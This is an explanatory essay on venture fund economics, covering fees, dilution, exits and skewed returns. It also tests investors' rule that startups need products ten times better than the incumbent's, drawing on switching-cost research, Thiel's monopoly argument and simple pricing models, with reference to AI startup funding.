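# Why venture investors look for products ten times better than the incumbent's, and which AI startups get funded as a result

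## How a venture fund works and what "ten times better" means

Venture capital is money invested in young private companies in return for part ownership. People in the business often repeat a rule of thumb, the tenfold rule, that a new product must be about ten times better than its closest substitute in some important respect or have no rival. They also advise against funding a cheaper version of an existing product if customers' total spending on such products is falling. This advice bears on which artificial intelligence (AI) products get built, because AI companies took 82.7 percent of the money in US venture deals in the first nine months of 2026, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Whether and why investors would follow the rule depends a good deal on how they are paid and when they have to give the money back.

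### Where the money comes from and when it must go back

A venture fund is a pool of money that buys minority stakes in young companies and profits when it sells them. The yearbook of the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's US trade body, describes the usual fund as a partnership (NVCA, 2026). A venture firm manages the fund and chooses the companies, while "limited partners" supply most of the capital and stay out of daily decisions. Most limited partners are institutions such as pension funds, university endowments and state-owned investment funds, but some are rich families. The managers usually add a little of their own money. Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025* (2025) puts the median at 1.7 percent of the fund, using records from the company, which tracks ownership for startups and funds.

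Managers earn an annual fee, typically 2 percent of the money that the limited partners have committed, however the investments turn out. They also take a share of the profits, typically 20 percent, once the limited partners have their capital back, usually with a return of 8 percent a year. In NVCA's example, a $100 million fund returns $300 million, and the managers keep about $40 million of the $200 million profit. Ten years of fees on the same fund would come to $20 million. The larger part of the managers' income therefore depends on exits, the sales or stock-market listings through which investors turn a stake into cash.

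The partnership has a fixed life, typically ten years with an option to extend by one or two. Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, argue that this limit draws managers towards ideas whose worth becomes clear quickly, and often leads them to sell before a company has finished growing. A longer wait also lowers the annual return. A return multiple is the money received from an investment divided by the money put in, and a multiple of ten amounts to about 26 percent a year over ten years but only about 18 percent over fourteen.

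Institutional Investor's *The New Reality of the 14 Year Venture Capital Fund* reports a 2013 analysis of more than 100 technology funds, in which the median fund took slightly more than fourteen years to end and only 7 percent ended within ten. Newer funds look no faster. In Carta's data, only 16 percent of funds that started in 2017 had paid back their investors' capital by the end of 2025 (Walker, 2026, *How Long Do LPs Wait for VC Funds to Return Capital*). Part of the reason is that companies stay private for longer. Those that listed in 2025 did so a median of 7.85 years after their first venture round, a record in NVCA's figures, although companies that were acquired took only about five. A fund that first backs a company in year three and waits the median time for a listing will be almost eleven years old when the company lists.

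So the ten-year limit is more a source of pressure than a strict deadline. Venture firms still need to return cash, because limited partners who have received little from old funds have less to commit to new ones, and a firm needs to raise its next fund to stay in business.

A minority stake in a company that never exits is therefore worth little to a fund. Suppose a fund paid $4 million for what is now 10 percent of a firm with steady profits of $5 million a year. Even if the firm paid out all its profits, the fund would need eight years to recover its money. Young companies rarely pay out anything, and a 10 percent owner cannot force them to do so or to sell. Goodwin's *Extending Fund Lifespans* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that venture managers typically hold minority stakes and lack full control over the timing of an exit.

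There are limited ways round this. A fund can sell its stake to another investor, and NVCA estimates that $106.3 billion of such sales took place in 2025. Buyers mostly want well-known startups, though, and twenty startups made up 86.4 percent of the value traded on one platform late that year. Managers can also move a company into a new fund they also run, which lets some limited partners cash out but delays the real exit. For everyone else, the gain remains unrealized. PitchBook and NVCA counted just 18 listings in the third quarter of 2026, against 992 private companies worth at least $1 billion each and $5.7 trillion in total. The median fund started in the past decade had still paid out less than its investors had put in, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026).

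By NVCA's estimate, between a quarter and a third of the money that went into US venture-backed companies in 2025 came from outside the venture industry, including from hedge funds, corporations and state investment funds. A corporation that buys a stake in one of its own customers isn't bound by a fund's ten-year term and may want something other than an exit. The way venture funds work can therefore explain only part of the investment in startups.

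### One startup from first round to exit

Startups raise money in rounds called seed, Series A, Series B and so on. In each round the company creates and sells new shares, so existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. Investors call this dilution. *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) gives median figures for software companies' rounds in the first half of 2026. The table shows an imaginary startup that raises the median amount in every round. One fund buys the entire seed round and nothing afterwards.

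| Round | Cash raised | Company's value after the round | Share sold | Seed fund's share | Value of that share on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $4.1m | $24.3m | 18% | 18.0% | $4.4m |
| Series A | $14.4m | $80m | 18% | 14.8% | $11.8m |
| Series B | $25m | $191m | 12% | 13.0% | $24.8m |
| Series C | about $40m | $391m | about 10% | 11.7% | $45.7m |
| Series D | $63m | $789m | 8% | 10.8% | $84.9m |

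Each figure in the first three columns of numbers is a separate median, so the rows do not multiply out exactly. At Series A the new investors take 18 percent, which leaves 82 percent for the earlier owners, so the seed fund's 18 percent stake becomes 0.18 × 0.82, or 14.8 percent. Every later round dilutes the stake in the same way. Investors accept this because the stake's paper value grows nearly twentyfold while its size shrinks by two fifths.

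If a buyer then pays $1 billion for the company, the fund receives about $107 million, or 26 times its money. Without dilution it would have received $180 million. The fund could have kept its 18 percent by buying 18 percent of every later round, but that would have cost another $25.6 million, six times the original cheque. Marquette Associates' *The VC Convergence Era* reports that real funds have the same problem, because the median company worth over $1 billion takes 9.2 years to exit and early investors often lack the capital to keep their share for that long. Founders give up even more, with the median founding team in Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* owning 56 percent after the seed round and 16.1 percent by Series C, partly because the company also sets shares aside for employees.

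A lower sale price changes payouts by more than the ownership percentages suggest. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything. By Series D the imaginary startup has raised $146.5 million, so a sale for $100 million would not fully repay its investors. If they all rank equally, the seed fund gets $2.8 million, about two thirds of what it paid. If the later investors rank ahead of it, the seed fund gets nothing. The founders get nothing in either case.

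Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, is at the other extreme. SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy it in June 2026, days after SpaceX's own stock-market listing (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The deal closed on August 14 at a value of $60 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*), making each 1 percent of Anysphere worth $600 million. SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares, so investors who wanted cash still had to sell them.

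### Three claims that share a number

"10x" can describe a product or an investment, and people switch between the two meanings. Smart Bear's *Laws of 10x found everywhere* (2016), a blog post for startup founders, puts both under a single "10x Rule", saying that winning products have an attribute ten times better than any competitor's and that venture investors must back "10x winners". People often add a claim about competition. Thiel and Masters's *Zero to One*, the best-known statement of the tenfold rule, treats a tenfold technical lead as a route to monopoly.

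These are separate claims. Whether a product is ten times better depends on how it compares with the incumbent, meaning whatever customers use now. Whether an investment returns ten times its cost depends on what the fund paid and what it got back. Whether a company faces a rival depends on who else sells something similar.

Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose a fund pays $4 million for a stake in a startup whose software checks invoices, and dilution reduces that stake to 10 percent by the time the startup is sold. To get ten times its money, the fund needs the startup to sell for $400 million.

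Suppose the software checks an invoice in six seconds and the incumbent's takes a minute. Within a year two other startups match that speed, all of them cut their prices, and the company sells for $30 million. The fund gets back at most $3 million, even though the product was ten times faster than the incumbent's.

Now suppose the software is barely better than the incumbent's and has half a dozen rivals, but a large accounting firm buys the company for $400 million to get its customers. The fund makes ten times its money. If the fund had paid $20 million for the same stake, it would have made only twice its money, with the same product and market.

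Or suppose the software reads only one kind of customs form, which forty shipping companies use. It works twice as fast as a clerk, and nobody else bothers to enter so small a market. The company has no rival, earns its founders a living and never exits, so the fund gets nothing. (Even here there is a substitute, since the shipping companies could go back to the clerk.)

So a list of investments that returned tenfold is not evidence of how good the products were, and a monopoly can be too small to interest a fund.

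### What "better" can measure

Whether a product is "better" than the incumbent's depends on the measure. It may be faster, cheaper or more accurate, cover a wider range of cases, or do a job that nobody could do before. A buyer cares about the whole job, and the measure may capture only a small part of it.

Making one step of a task ten times faster or cheaper cuts the task's total time or cost by 0.9 × *f*, where *f* is the fraction of the total that the step originally took up. If an invoice takes an hour to process, with six minutes spent reading it and the rest spent chasing approvals, then *f* is 0.1, and software that reads ten times faster saves 9 percent of the hour. If reading took fifty minutes, the same software would save 75 percent. Similarly, a product at a tenth of the incumbent's price saves little overall when the licence costs far less than the wages of the people who use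 it.

Accuracy is different because it tends to matter at thresholds. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is a tenfold gain, but a buyer who must still have a person check every invoice saves almost nothing. A smaller improvement that let the buyer stop checking could be worth far more. The value of range depends on the customer. Software that reads forty languages instead of four is no better for a company whose suppliers all write in English. When a product does something new, "ten times better" has no literal meaning because there is no existing product to measure it against. The useful comparison is with whatever people did to get by without it.

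All this makes the rule easy to apply after the fact. Almost any successful product was ten times better than its predecessor on some measure, and an admirer can pick that measure once the product has succeeded. What investors tell founders is also weak evidence of what they fund. An investor may believe in the rule and still back a modest improvement because the price was low or a respected firm had already invested. Lerner and Nanda note that scholars know much less about how venture investors choose companies than about the contracts they sign and what they do after investing. A proper test of the rule would have to include companies that investors turned down as well as those they funded.

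There are four possible explanations for what investors are doing. First, customers may refuse to switch products for a modest gain, and rivals may soon match it, so that only a very large advantage builds a lasting business. Second, funds may need a few enormous exits to make up for many losses, in which case the size of the possible outcome matters more than the quality of the product. Third, price competition may push prices down towards costs and leave little profit, especially where customers' total spending is shrinking. Fourth, investors may in practice back founders they rate highly and companies that are already growing fast or attracting other investors, and use the tenfold rule mainly to explain the choice.

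## The case that a new product must be far better or have no rival

Investors who ask for a product ten times better than the incumbent's may be right about how customers and competitors behave. Customers dislike switching products, competitors catch up with most advances, and companies that sell similar things cut prices until little profit remains. If all this holds, a startup with a modest improvement will win few customers and make little money from them.

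Thiel and Masters justify the tenfold threshold mostly by how buyers react. They expect buyers to see anything smaller as "a marginal improvement", which is hard to sell in a crowded market. One of their examples is PayPal, which Thiel co-founded. Sellers on eBay used to wait seven to ten days for a buyer's cheque, but PayPal let buyers pay as soon as an auction ended. Another example is Amazon, which opened in 1995 with at least ten times as many books as any other bookstore.

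Both products succeeded, so they don't show how many tenfold improvements failed or how many smaller ones did well. Thiel (2014), in *Peter Thiel Stanford lecture (Competition is for Losers)*, called the figure a "somewhat arbitrary rule of thumb". The case for the rule therefore has to rest on evidence about buyers, competitors and profits.

### Why customers keep what they have

A switching cost is the money, time or habits a customer gives up, or the risk they take on, when they change products. *Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers* (Gourville, 2006, *Harvard Business Review*) gives everyday examples. People who change mobile networks may pay an activation fee, drivers who change from manual to automatic cars must learn new habits, and households that replaced their video recorders with DVD players could no longer play their tapes.

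Suppose moving to a new invoice program would cost a company $70,000, mostly for retraining staff and transferring records. If the program saves $20,000 a year, the company needs three and a half years to recover the money and may sensibly decide not to switch. If it saves $40,000 a year, the company recovers the money in 21 months. How large an improvement must be to justify switching depends on how much the company spends on processing invoices. A company that spends $5 million a year would save $100,000 a year from a 2 percent improvement and recover the $70,000 within nine months.

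Gourville argues that psychology adds to these costs. Customers give too much weight to the features they would lose, and product developers give too much weight to the features they have added. He puts each error at a factor of three and multiplies them to get a ninefold mismatch between what developers think customers want and what they actually want.

Suppose a new program has extra features worth $30 to a customer, who would have to give up old features worth $20. The switch is worth making, but a customer who counts losses three times over compares a gain of $30 with a loss of $60 and declines. A developer who triples the value of the new features compares $90 with $20 and expects a sale. In general, the customer switches only when the gains are more than three times the losses, while the developer expects a sale whenever the gains are more than a third of the losses. The ninefold figure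 is the ratio between those two thresholds. People who cite it as the improvement a product needs have misread it, because customers need gains worth only three times what they give up. If they give up nothing, even a small gain should be enough.

A fair amount of evidence supports the buyers' factor of three. In experiments published in 1990, the economist Richard Thaler and his colleagues gave some people coffee mugs and asked how much they would sell them for. In one trial the owners wanted $7.12 on average, while people without a mug valued it at $3.12. In another the figures were $7.00 and $3.50. Researchers call this gap the endowment effect. Gourville reports ratios of between two and four for goods such as lottery tickets, hunting licences and wine. He also cites a survey in which 1,500 Pacific Gas and Electric customers wanted three to four times as much money to put up with a power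 cut as they would pay to avoid one. Most people also turn down a bet with even odds unless they could win two to three times what they could lose.

So three is roughly the middle of the range, and the mug experiments, which most resemble buying an ordinary product, fall near the bottom. Other studies that Gourville cites found that the factor rose to about four as people owned something for longer, which would favour long-established products.

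In another well-known experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch let one group of students choose between a mug and a large bar of Swiss chocolate, and 56 percent took the mug. He gave a second group mugs and a third group chocolate, then offered each student a swap. Only 11 percent of the mug owners and 10 percent of the chocolate owners accepted, although about half of each group should have preferred the other item. The students were reluctant to trade, but Knetsch did not test how much better the alternative had to be, and a slightly larger bar of chocolate might have been enough.

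Gourville offers much less evidence for the developers' factor of three. He reasons that people who have spent years on a product come to treat it as normal, and so overvalue it as the mug owners did. He cites research in which people who knew the answer to a puzzle overestimated how many others would solve it. He also points to well-known disappointments such as the Segway scooter, which sold about 6,000 units in its first 18 months against projections of 50,000 to 100,000. But forecasts go wrong for many reasons, and he cites no study that measured how far developers overvalue what they make, so he has in effect reused the consumers' factor of three.

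Researchers also disagree about why owners ask for more. Gourville relies on loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that scientists have kept believing in loss aversion despite evidence against it. Gal had run a version of the mug experiment in 2003 and found the usual gap, but most of his subjects didn't seem to care much about the mugs, according to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*. He began to suspect inertia, meaning that people with no strong feelings about a mug keep what they have because that takes the least effort. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, think that Gal and Rucker overstate their conclusion, but agree that loss aversion is less universal than researchers had assumed and that the endowment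 effect has several possible explanations.

One of those explanations is that everybody is trying to avoid a bad deal. In *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market*, Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues (2020) gave some volunteers a water bottle that the University of Warwick's shop sold for £6.99. The median owner wanted £4 for it and the median buyer offered £1. Yet both groups gave similar estimates of what water bottles cost, from the cheapest on the market to the most expensive. In another experiment, owning a product made no difference to what people thought a product of its quality should cost. Owners asked for roughly that price, while buyers offered far less.

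Achtypi and colleagues describe earlier work by Weaver and Frederick that supports the same conclusion. When the price tag on some candy read $4.00 instead of $1.49, the sellers' average price rose from $1.58 to $2.88, while the buyers' offers rose only from $1.20 to $1.54. The sellers seem to have based their prices on the market price more than on any attachment to the candy.

What a startup has to offer depends on why customers are reluctant to switch. If the reason is inertia, making the switch effortless may work as well as making the product much better, and if customers are looking for a bargain, a low price may be enough. Only loss aversion suggests that the gains have to exceed the losses by some multiple. The experiments also used mugs, which are very different from what most startups sell. A company that replaces its accounting software isn't selling the old program, and the manager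 who decides is spending the company's money. The experiments give good reason to expect customers to be reluctant, but they don't establish a factor of three in every market.

Gourville's article includes a tenfold improvement as one of several remedies. He takes the figure from Andy Grove of Intel, who claimed that an innovation must offer ten times the benefits of the alternatives to transform an industry rapidly. The examples are medical, such as the improvement of MRI scans over X-rays, and include no measurements. Gourville calls improvements on this scale rare, and much of his advice is about asking customers to change less.

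Some products don't need to be ten times better than the incumbent's, because buyers have little to give up by choosing them. By the end of 2005 Americans had bought more than 80 million DVD players but only 4 million TiVo recorders. TiVo could pause live television, while a DVD player mostly did what a video recorder already did and so fitted people's habits. Toyota sold more than 100,000 Prius hybrids in the United States that year, and a Prius drove much like any other car. Burton sold its snowboards to young people who hadn't yet taken up skiing and so had nothing to give up.

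### How long a lead lasts

A startup has to beat the incumbent's product as it will be at launch, after the incumbent has had a year or two to improve it. Suppose a startup designs something twice as good as the incumbent's current product and takes two years to build it, while the incumbent improves its product by 30 percent a year. By launch, the incumbent's product is 1.69 times as good as it was, and the startup's advantage has shrunk from 100 percent to 18 percent. A product designed to be ten times better would still be almost six times better at launch.

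If the incumbent's product improves at a yearly rate *g* and the startup never improves its design, a product *m* times better stays ahead for ln *m* / ln(1 + *g*) years from the day the startup settles its design. The table gives a few cases.

| Startup's design compared with the incumbent's product | Incumbent improves 10% a year | 30% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as good | 7.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.0 year |
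| Three times as good | 11.5 years | 4.2 years | 1.6 years |
| Ten times as good | 24.2 years | 8.8 years | 3.3 years |

A tenfold lead lasts a little over three times as long as a twofold one, however fast the incumbent improves. If products in a market improve slowly, a twofold lead may last for most of a venture fund's ten-year life. But if they double in quality every year, even a tenfold lead disappears in less than the five years or so a startup typically takes to find an acquirer.

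Thiel told his Stanford audience that something like this happened to makers of disk drives in the 1980s. A company could build the best drive and take over the whole market, only to be replaced two years later. Over fifteen years customers got vastly better drives, but the companies' founders didn't benefit. Thiel gave no figures for this example. He concluded that founders should be able to explain why their advance will be the last big one for a long time, or how they will keep improving too fast for anyone to catch up. A startup that improves as quickly as the incumbent keeps even a modest lead indefinitely.

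A rival can also copy a product outright, and then the size of the original lead offers little protection. In two chapters of their book, starting with *All Happy Companies Are Different*, Thiel and Masters describe how rivals copied the iPhone card reader that the startup Square released in October 2010. They call it the first good way to take card payments on a phone. By March 2012, the Canadian company NetSecure, the software firm Intuit and PayPal had all released their own readers. Square still grew into a large public company, so copying isn't always fatal. But seventeen months is a short time for a startup, and incumbents can move even faster when they have the same AI models as the startup they are copying.

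A company can lose its lead for reasons other than a rival's better product. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and startup investor, gave the example of Friendster, an early social network that lost its lead to MySpace. He blamed the lack of a marketing strategy, according to Stanford eCorner's *Facing Competition through Innovation* (2007). Hoffman said he preferred to invest where there was no real competitor or, failing that, where competitors were slow. He thought anyone facing a smart, aggressive competitor had to be very sure of what they were doing.

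An investor has reason to care whether a company's lead will last well beyond the sale of the company. Thiel recalled valuing PayPal in March 2001, when it was 27 months old and growing by 100 percent a year. He discounted future cash by about 30 percent a year, which means treating $130 due in a year as worth $100 today. In that valuation, about three quarters of the company's value came from cash it would receive in 2011 or later. A fund that sells its stake after six years won't receive that cash, but the buyer is paying for it and will pay much less if they think the lead will be gone in two years.

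This is why investors ask about defensibility, meaning whatever stops rivals from copying a product and competing away its profit. Besides technology, Thiel and Masters list several sources of it, including a strong brand. Some products, such as social networks, become more useful as more people join. In other businesses, the largest company has the lowest costs because it spreads its spending on engineering and offices over more sales. In Stanford eCorner's *Capitalism and Competitive Advantage* (2016), Mike Maples Jr., an early investor in Twitter and Lyft, similarly says that startups do best with a "structural competitive advantage" that grows with the business, and that proving they are better than others isn't enough. A network that becomes more useful as it grows could protect a product that is only slightly better than its rivals, but even a tenfold technical lead may be brief without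 any such protection.

### How much of the value a company keeps

A product can be far better than the old one and widely used, yet earn its maker almost nothing. Thiel describes a valuable company as one that creates X dollars of value for the world and keeps Y percent of it, and stresses that X and Y are independent. His favourite example compares airlines with Google. According to *All Happy Companies Are Different*, US airlines took in $160 billion in 2012 but made 37 cents per passenger trip, on an average one-way fare of $178. Google took in $50 billion that year and kept 21 percent of it as profit.

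Thiel and Masters explain the difference with two models from economics. Under perfect competition, every firm sells an identical product at the market price. If profits are good, other firms enter, supply rises and the price falls until the extra profit is gone. A monopolist has no such competitors and can choose the price that suits it best. Thiel and Masters go as far as saying that "monopoly is the condition of every successful business". They use the word to mean a company so much better than the rest that nobody else sells "a close substitute", and they exclude companies that owe their position to illegal tactics or government favours.

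A startup can't begin by dominating a large market, so Thiel and Masters advise it to take over a very small one and expand. PayPal concentrated on a few thousand high-volume sellers on eBay and was serving a quarter of them within three months. Facebook started with Harvard students, and Amazon with books. Starting small answers the worry that a company without rivals may be too small to interest a venture fund, but only if the company can expand. Thiel and Masters concede that eBay, whose auctions worked well for collectors' items but badly for pencils, ended up smaller than people had expected in 2004.

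*Zero to One* also argues that the clearest way to make a tenfold improvement is to invent something completely new, such as a cure for baldness or a drug that safely removes the need for sleep, because "the increase in value is theoretically infinite". But any positive value is infinitely greater than zero, so this ratio doesn't show how much a new product is worth. A gadget worth $5 to each of a hundred people would be an infinite improvement if nothing like it existed, yet its total value would be only $500. A product may also have no rival simply because it has no customers. PayPal's first product let people send money between PalmPilots, the pocket computers of the time. It had no competitors, but the book acknowledges that nobody needed it.

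The broader claim about monopoly has drawn objections. Mises Wire's *Peter Thiel on Monopoly and Competition* points out that Thiel uses "monopoly" to mean a successful firm's large market share, and "competition" to mean a textbook world of tiny, identical firms that earn no profit. Most companies fall between these. Two programs that do the same job may appeal to different customers, which lets each charge somewhat more than its costs. Thiel acknowledged in his lecture that dividing all businesses into two kinds was an "extreme binary view", but maintained that there was "shockingly little" in between.

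The claim is also hard to test. Thiel and Masters say that a business succeeds exactly to the extent that it does something others cannot. If doing something others cannot makes a company a monopoly, then every successful company is one by definition, and the rule can't help an investor predict which startup will succeed.

*Zero to One* acknowledges that people can easily redraw a market to suit themselves. The owner of the only British restaurant in Palo Alto has a monopoly on British food there but dozens of competitors for lunch. Google had about 68 percent of the search market in 2014, but even if it had sold every search advertisement in the United States, it would have had only 3.4 percent of world advertising. Founders who tell investors they have no competition can define their market as narrowly as the restaurant owner does. Investors would learn more by asking where the customers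 would go if the price rose by 10 percent.

Hoffman (2014), in *Entrepreneurship And Competition In Peter Thiel’s Zero To One*, called the book's case against competition ingenious but thought it "would be a shame" if it became conventional wisdom. Hoffman also likes markets without serious competitors, so he and Thiel seem to agree more on where to invest than on whether competition is bad. The slogan "Competition Is for Losers" came from the *Wall Street Journal*'s headline for an excerpt from the book, as Thiel explained in Knowledge at Wharton's *Peter Thiel’s Notes on Startups*.

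### Testing the number ten

Economists have asked since the early 1960s how large an advance must be before the old product stops limiting what the innovator can charge. They call an advance that large a drastic innovation, and a small example is enough to find the threshold.

Suppose customers buy *Q* = 100 − *P* units of a product when its price is *P* dollars. At $60 they buy 40 units, and they buy one more for each dollar the price falls. The incumbents make the product for $60 a unit, and competition among them keeps the price at $60. A startup finds a way to make the same product for less, at *c* dollars a unit. If it had no rivals, its profit would be (*P* − *c*) × (100 − *P*), which is highest at a price of (100 + *c*) / 2.

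If the startup's cost is $50 per unit, it would like to charge $75, but customers can get the old product for $60. It has to charge just under $60, so it sells 40 units and earns about $400. If its cost is $20, its best price is exactly $60, and it earns $1,600. It would charge the same if the incumbents closed down, so the advance becomes drastic at this cost, which is one third of the old product's price. If its cost is $6, its best price is $53, which undercuts the incumbents, and it earns $2,209.

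The table extends the same example to cases where the incumbents cut their cost and price to $50, customers lose $10 a unit by switching, or both.

| Startup's cost | Cost advantage at the start | Profit at first | If incumbents' cost falls to $50 | If switching costs customers $10 a unit | If both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1.2 times | $400 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $30 | 2 times | $1,200 | $1,000 | $800 | $500 |
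| $20 | 3 times | $1,600 | $1,500 | $1,200 | $1,000 |
| $6 | 10 times | $2,209 | $2,200 | $1,764 | $1,700 |

These figures support much of what investors believe. The startup with a small advantage loses all its profit if either problem arises. If both arise, the startup with a twofold advantage keeps 42 percent of its original profit, and the one with a tenfold advantage keeps 77 percent. An investor who can't predict how incumbents will respond has good reason to prefer the larger advantage.

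But profit doesn't jump at a tenfold advantage. Going from a twofold to a threefold advantage adds $400 to the original profit, and going from threefold to tenfold adds only $609. Even a startup with no costs would earn just $2,500.

The cost advantage needed for a drastic innovation also depends on the market. If the incumbents' cost were $80, a startup with a cost of $60 could ignore them, even though their cost would be only a third higher than its own. If their cost were about $52.60, the startup's would have to be a tenth of that. At $50 or below, no advantage would be large enough, because even a startup with no costs would want to charge at least $50. But a startup can do well even when rivals limit its price. In the table, one earns $1,500 against incumbents who charge $50.

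An investor needs a profit that exceeds the cost of developing the product. If development costs $1,000, the twofold advantage is profitable at first but loses money if both problems arise. In that case, the threefold advantage just breaks even, and the tenfold one still makes $700. If development costs $300, a twofold advantage is enough in every column.

The rule can be read more charitably. Thiel and Masters ask for a tenfold improvement "in some important dimension", which may save much less on the whole job, as with the invoice software that only read faster. Making one step ten times cheaper could cut the total cost threefold, from $60 to $20, which is roughly the threshold in the example, but only if that step accounted for about three quarters of the original total.

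The number of customers matters at least as much as the size of the advantage. If six times as many people wanted the product at every price, the startup whose cost is $50 would earn about $2,400 at first, more than the startup with the tenfold advantage earns in the original market.

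## The case that fund arithmetic, not product quality, sets the bar

Investors may be looking less for superior products than for companies that could become enormous, because a few exits have to make up for all the disappointing investments. A much better product is only one way to get that big.

In *Dare to Do Legendary Things*, a talk to Stanford students, Mike Maples Jr. (2016) gave a strong version of this view. He said that ten of the 10,000 or more startups founded in a typical year create 97 percent of all exit value. He gave no source for the figure, but his own first fund had a similar pattern. The fund made more than 500 times its money on Twitter, and Maples said it made no difference that two of its other companies also went public.

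### What a $200 million fund needs

Suppose a fund has $200 million, pays no fees and puts $8 million into each of 25 companies. It aims to return $600 million and holds 15 percent of each company at exit, so together the companies must be worth $4 billion at that point. If one company supplies 60 percent of the return, or $360 million, it must be worth $2.4 billion. The fund would then get back 45 times the $8 million it invested in that company.

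Suppose a founder offers the fund a safe business that will certainly sell for $100 million. The fund would receive $15 million, almost twice what it paid, but it would need forty such sales to reach its $600 million target, and it has only 25 investments. It would do better on average with a company that had a one in twenty chance of selling for $2.4 billion and was otherwise worthless. The fund's share of that sale would be $360 million, a twentieth of which is $18 million.

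The fund would still do respectably if all 25 companies made safe sales at $100 million each. It would get back $375 million, or about 1.9 times its money. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy* (2026) reports Carta's finding that the median fund started in 2019 was worth 1.33 times what its investors had paid in, counting stakes it had not yet sold. Only about the top tenth had reached three times.

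But young companies with modest prospects also fail. If fifteen of the 25 companies fail and the other ten sell for $100 million each, the fund gets back $150 million and loses a quarter of its money. To break even, the fund would need the ten survivors to sell for an average of $133 million, and to reach its target, $400 million. An investor who expects most companies to fail therefore wants each one to have some chance of selling for far more than $100 million.

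The total exit value a fund needs equals the fund's size times its target multiple, divided by the share it holds at exit. The table keeps the target multiple at three and the share at 15 percent.

| Size of fund | Total exit value needed | Value of a company that supplies 60% of the return | Share of the target from a $100m sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55m | $1.1bn | $660m | 9.1% |
| $200m | $4bn | $2.4bn | 2.5% |
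| $1bn | $20bn | $12bn | 0.5% |
| $5bn | $100bn | $60bn | 0.1% |

Funds of all these sizes are realistic. Vicus, a new venture firm, closed its first fund at $55 million in 2026, and its founders told Fortune (2026) that they had turned down "way more" because a fund of the right size makes good returns achievable. Norwest closed a $4 billion fund in November, according to *Jensen Huang Resigns From Nvidia, Anthropic Eyes $1.4T IPO* (Dominguez, 2026). To reach its $15 billion target, a $5 billion fund would need one company worth as much as SpaceX paid for Anysphere, plus another $40 billion of exits. That target is about 7 percent of the $217 billion that NVCA counts as returned to investors in 2025.

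A large fund can lower the total exit value it needs by owning more of each company, but not by spreading its money over more companies. With 30 percent stakes, the $5 billion fund would need $50 billion of exits. Small funds often own less than 15 percent by the time of exit. First Round, an early investor in Uber, keeps its funds at around $150 million to $200 million and aims for 7.5 to 12.5 percent of a company at the seed stage, according to Venture Capital Archive's *VCA#053*. With the same dilution as in the imaginary startup described earlier, a 10 percent stake would shrink to 6 percent, and a $200 million fund would need $10 billion of exits.

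### Other ways to become a large company

Suppose buyers value a software company at eight times its annual sales. To be worth $2.4 billion, it needs sales of $300 million, which means 10,000 customers paying $30,000 a year each. If only 2,000 companies in the world have the problem its software solves, even a product ten times better than the incumbent's will fall short unless it can charge five times as much. In a market of a million companies, a slightly better product could reach $300 million by winning one company in a hundred.

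Maples almost always declines to invest when founders show him a chart of their product beating five competitors on features, because he wants a startup to be different, not just better. His firm backed the data-analysis company Ayasdi when it had some mathematics papers but no business plan. Few people outside the company understood its technique, so he wasn't very worried that others would copy it, but he had no idea whether anyone would pay for it.

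*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) describes two well-known cases, Google, which fits the tenfold rule quite well, and Airbnb, which fits it less easily. In 1999, Google claimed to have a better search engine than Yahoo, AltaVista and others in a crowded field. Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins invested $12.5 million each, and Sequoia made 320 times its money by 2005. Union Square Ventures turned Airbnb down in 2009 because the partners couldn't imagine air mattresses on living-room floors as the next hotel room. An air mattress is worse than a hotel bed on most measures, but within a few years Airbnb listed 500,000 properties, far more than any hotel chain.

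A fund's return also depends on when it sells. The Italian internet company Tiscali listed at €3.75 a share in October 1999, reached €61.59 the following March and had fallen below €3.15 by June 2002. *The European venture capital landscape* (Prencipe, 2017) reports that one early investor made more than 100 times its money, while another that sold eighteen months later made about 2.5 times.

Fund arithmetic can therefore explain why an investor turns down an excellent product in a tiny market, but not why an investor would turn down a modest improvement in a huge one. To turn that down, the investor must also believe that customers won't switch or that rivals will soon catch up.

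### How skewed the returns are

The argument depends on skewed returns, where a few investments produce most of a fund's gains. Kerr and colleagues looked for this pattern in a commercial database of US startups that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009. In *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, Levine (2014) published figures from Correlation Ventures, an investment firm whose algorithm helps choose companies. In *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*, Dixon (2015), who works at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, used records from Horsley Bridge, a limited partner in hundreds of funds. Prencipe studied investments by funds backed by the European Investment Fund, a public institution.

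| Source | What it covers | Lost money | Best investments | Their share of total returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr and colleagues | US startups first funded 1985–2009 | about 55% | 6% returned over 5 times their cost | about 50% |
| Levine | over 21,000 financings, 2004–2013 | 65% | 4% returned 10 times or more | not given |
| Dixon | investments by hundreds of funds since 1985 | no overall figure | top 6% or so | about 60% |
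| Prencipe | 2,065 European exits, 1996–2015 | about 70% | 4% returned over 5 times their cost | almost 50% |

The four samples agree well considering how differently the researchers collected them, but each has a weakness. Correlation counted financings, so a company that raised five rounds could appear five times. Horsley Bridge chose the funds in its records, and they may be better than average. Kerr and colleagues had no exit value for many companies, so they assumed that acquisitions with no reported value returned 1.5 times the money invested, and that companies with no new funding for three years returned a quarter of it. They found much the same skew under a wide range of other assumptions.

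In the European data, funds still held 42.5 percent of the 3,592 investments, and some of these may turn out to be the best. But profitable sales came after 5.1 years on average and write-offs after 4.9, so there is no strong sign that winners take much longer.

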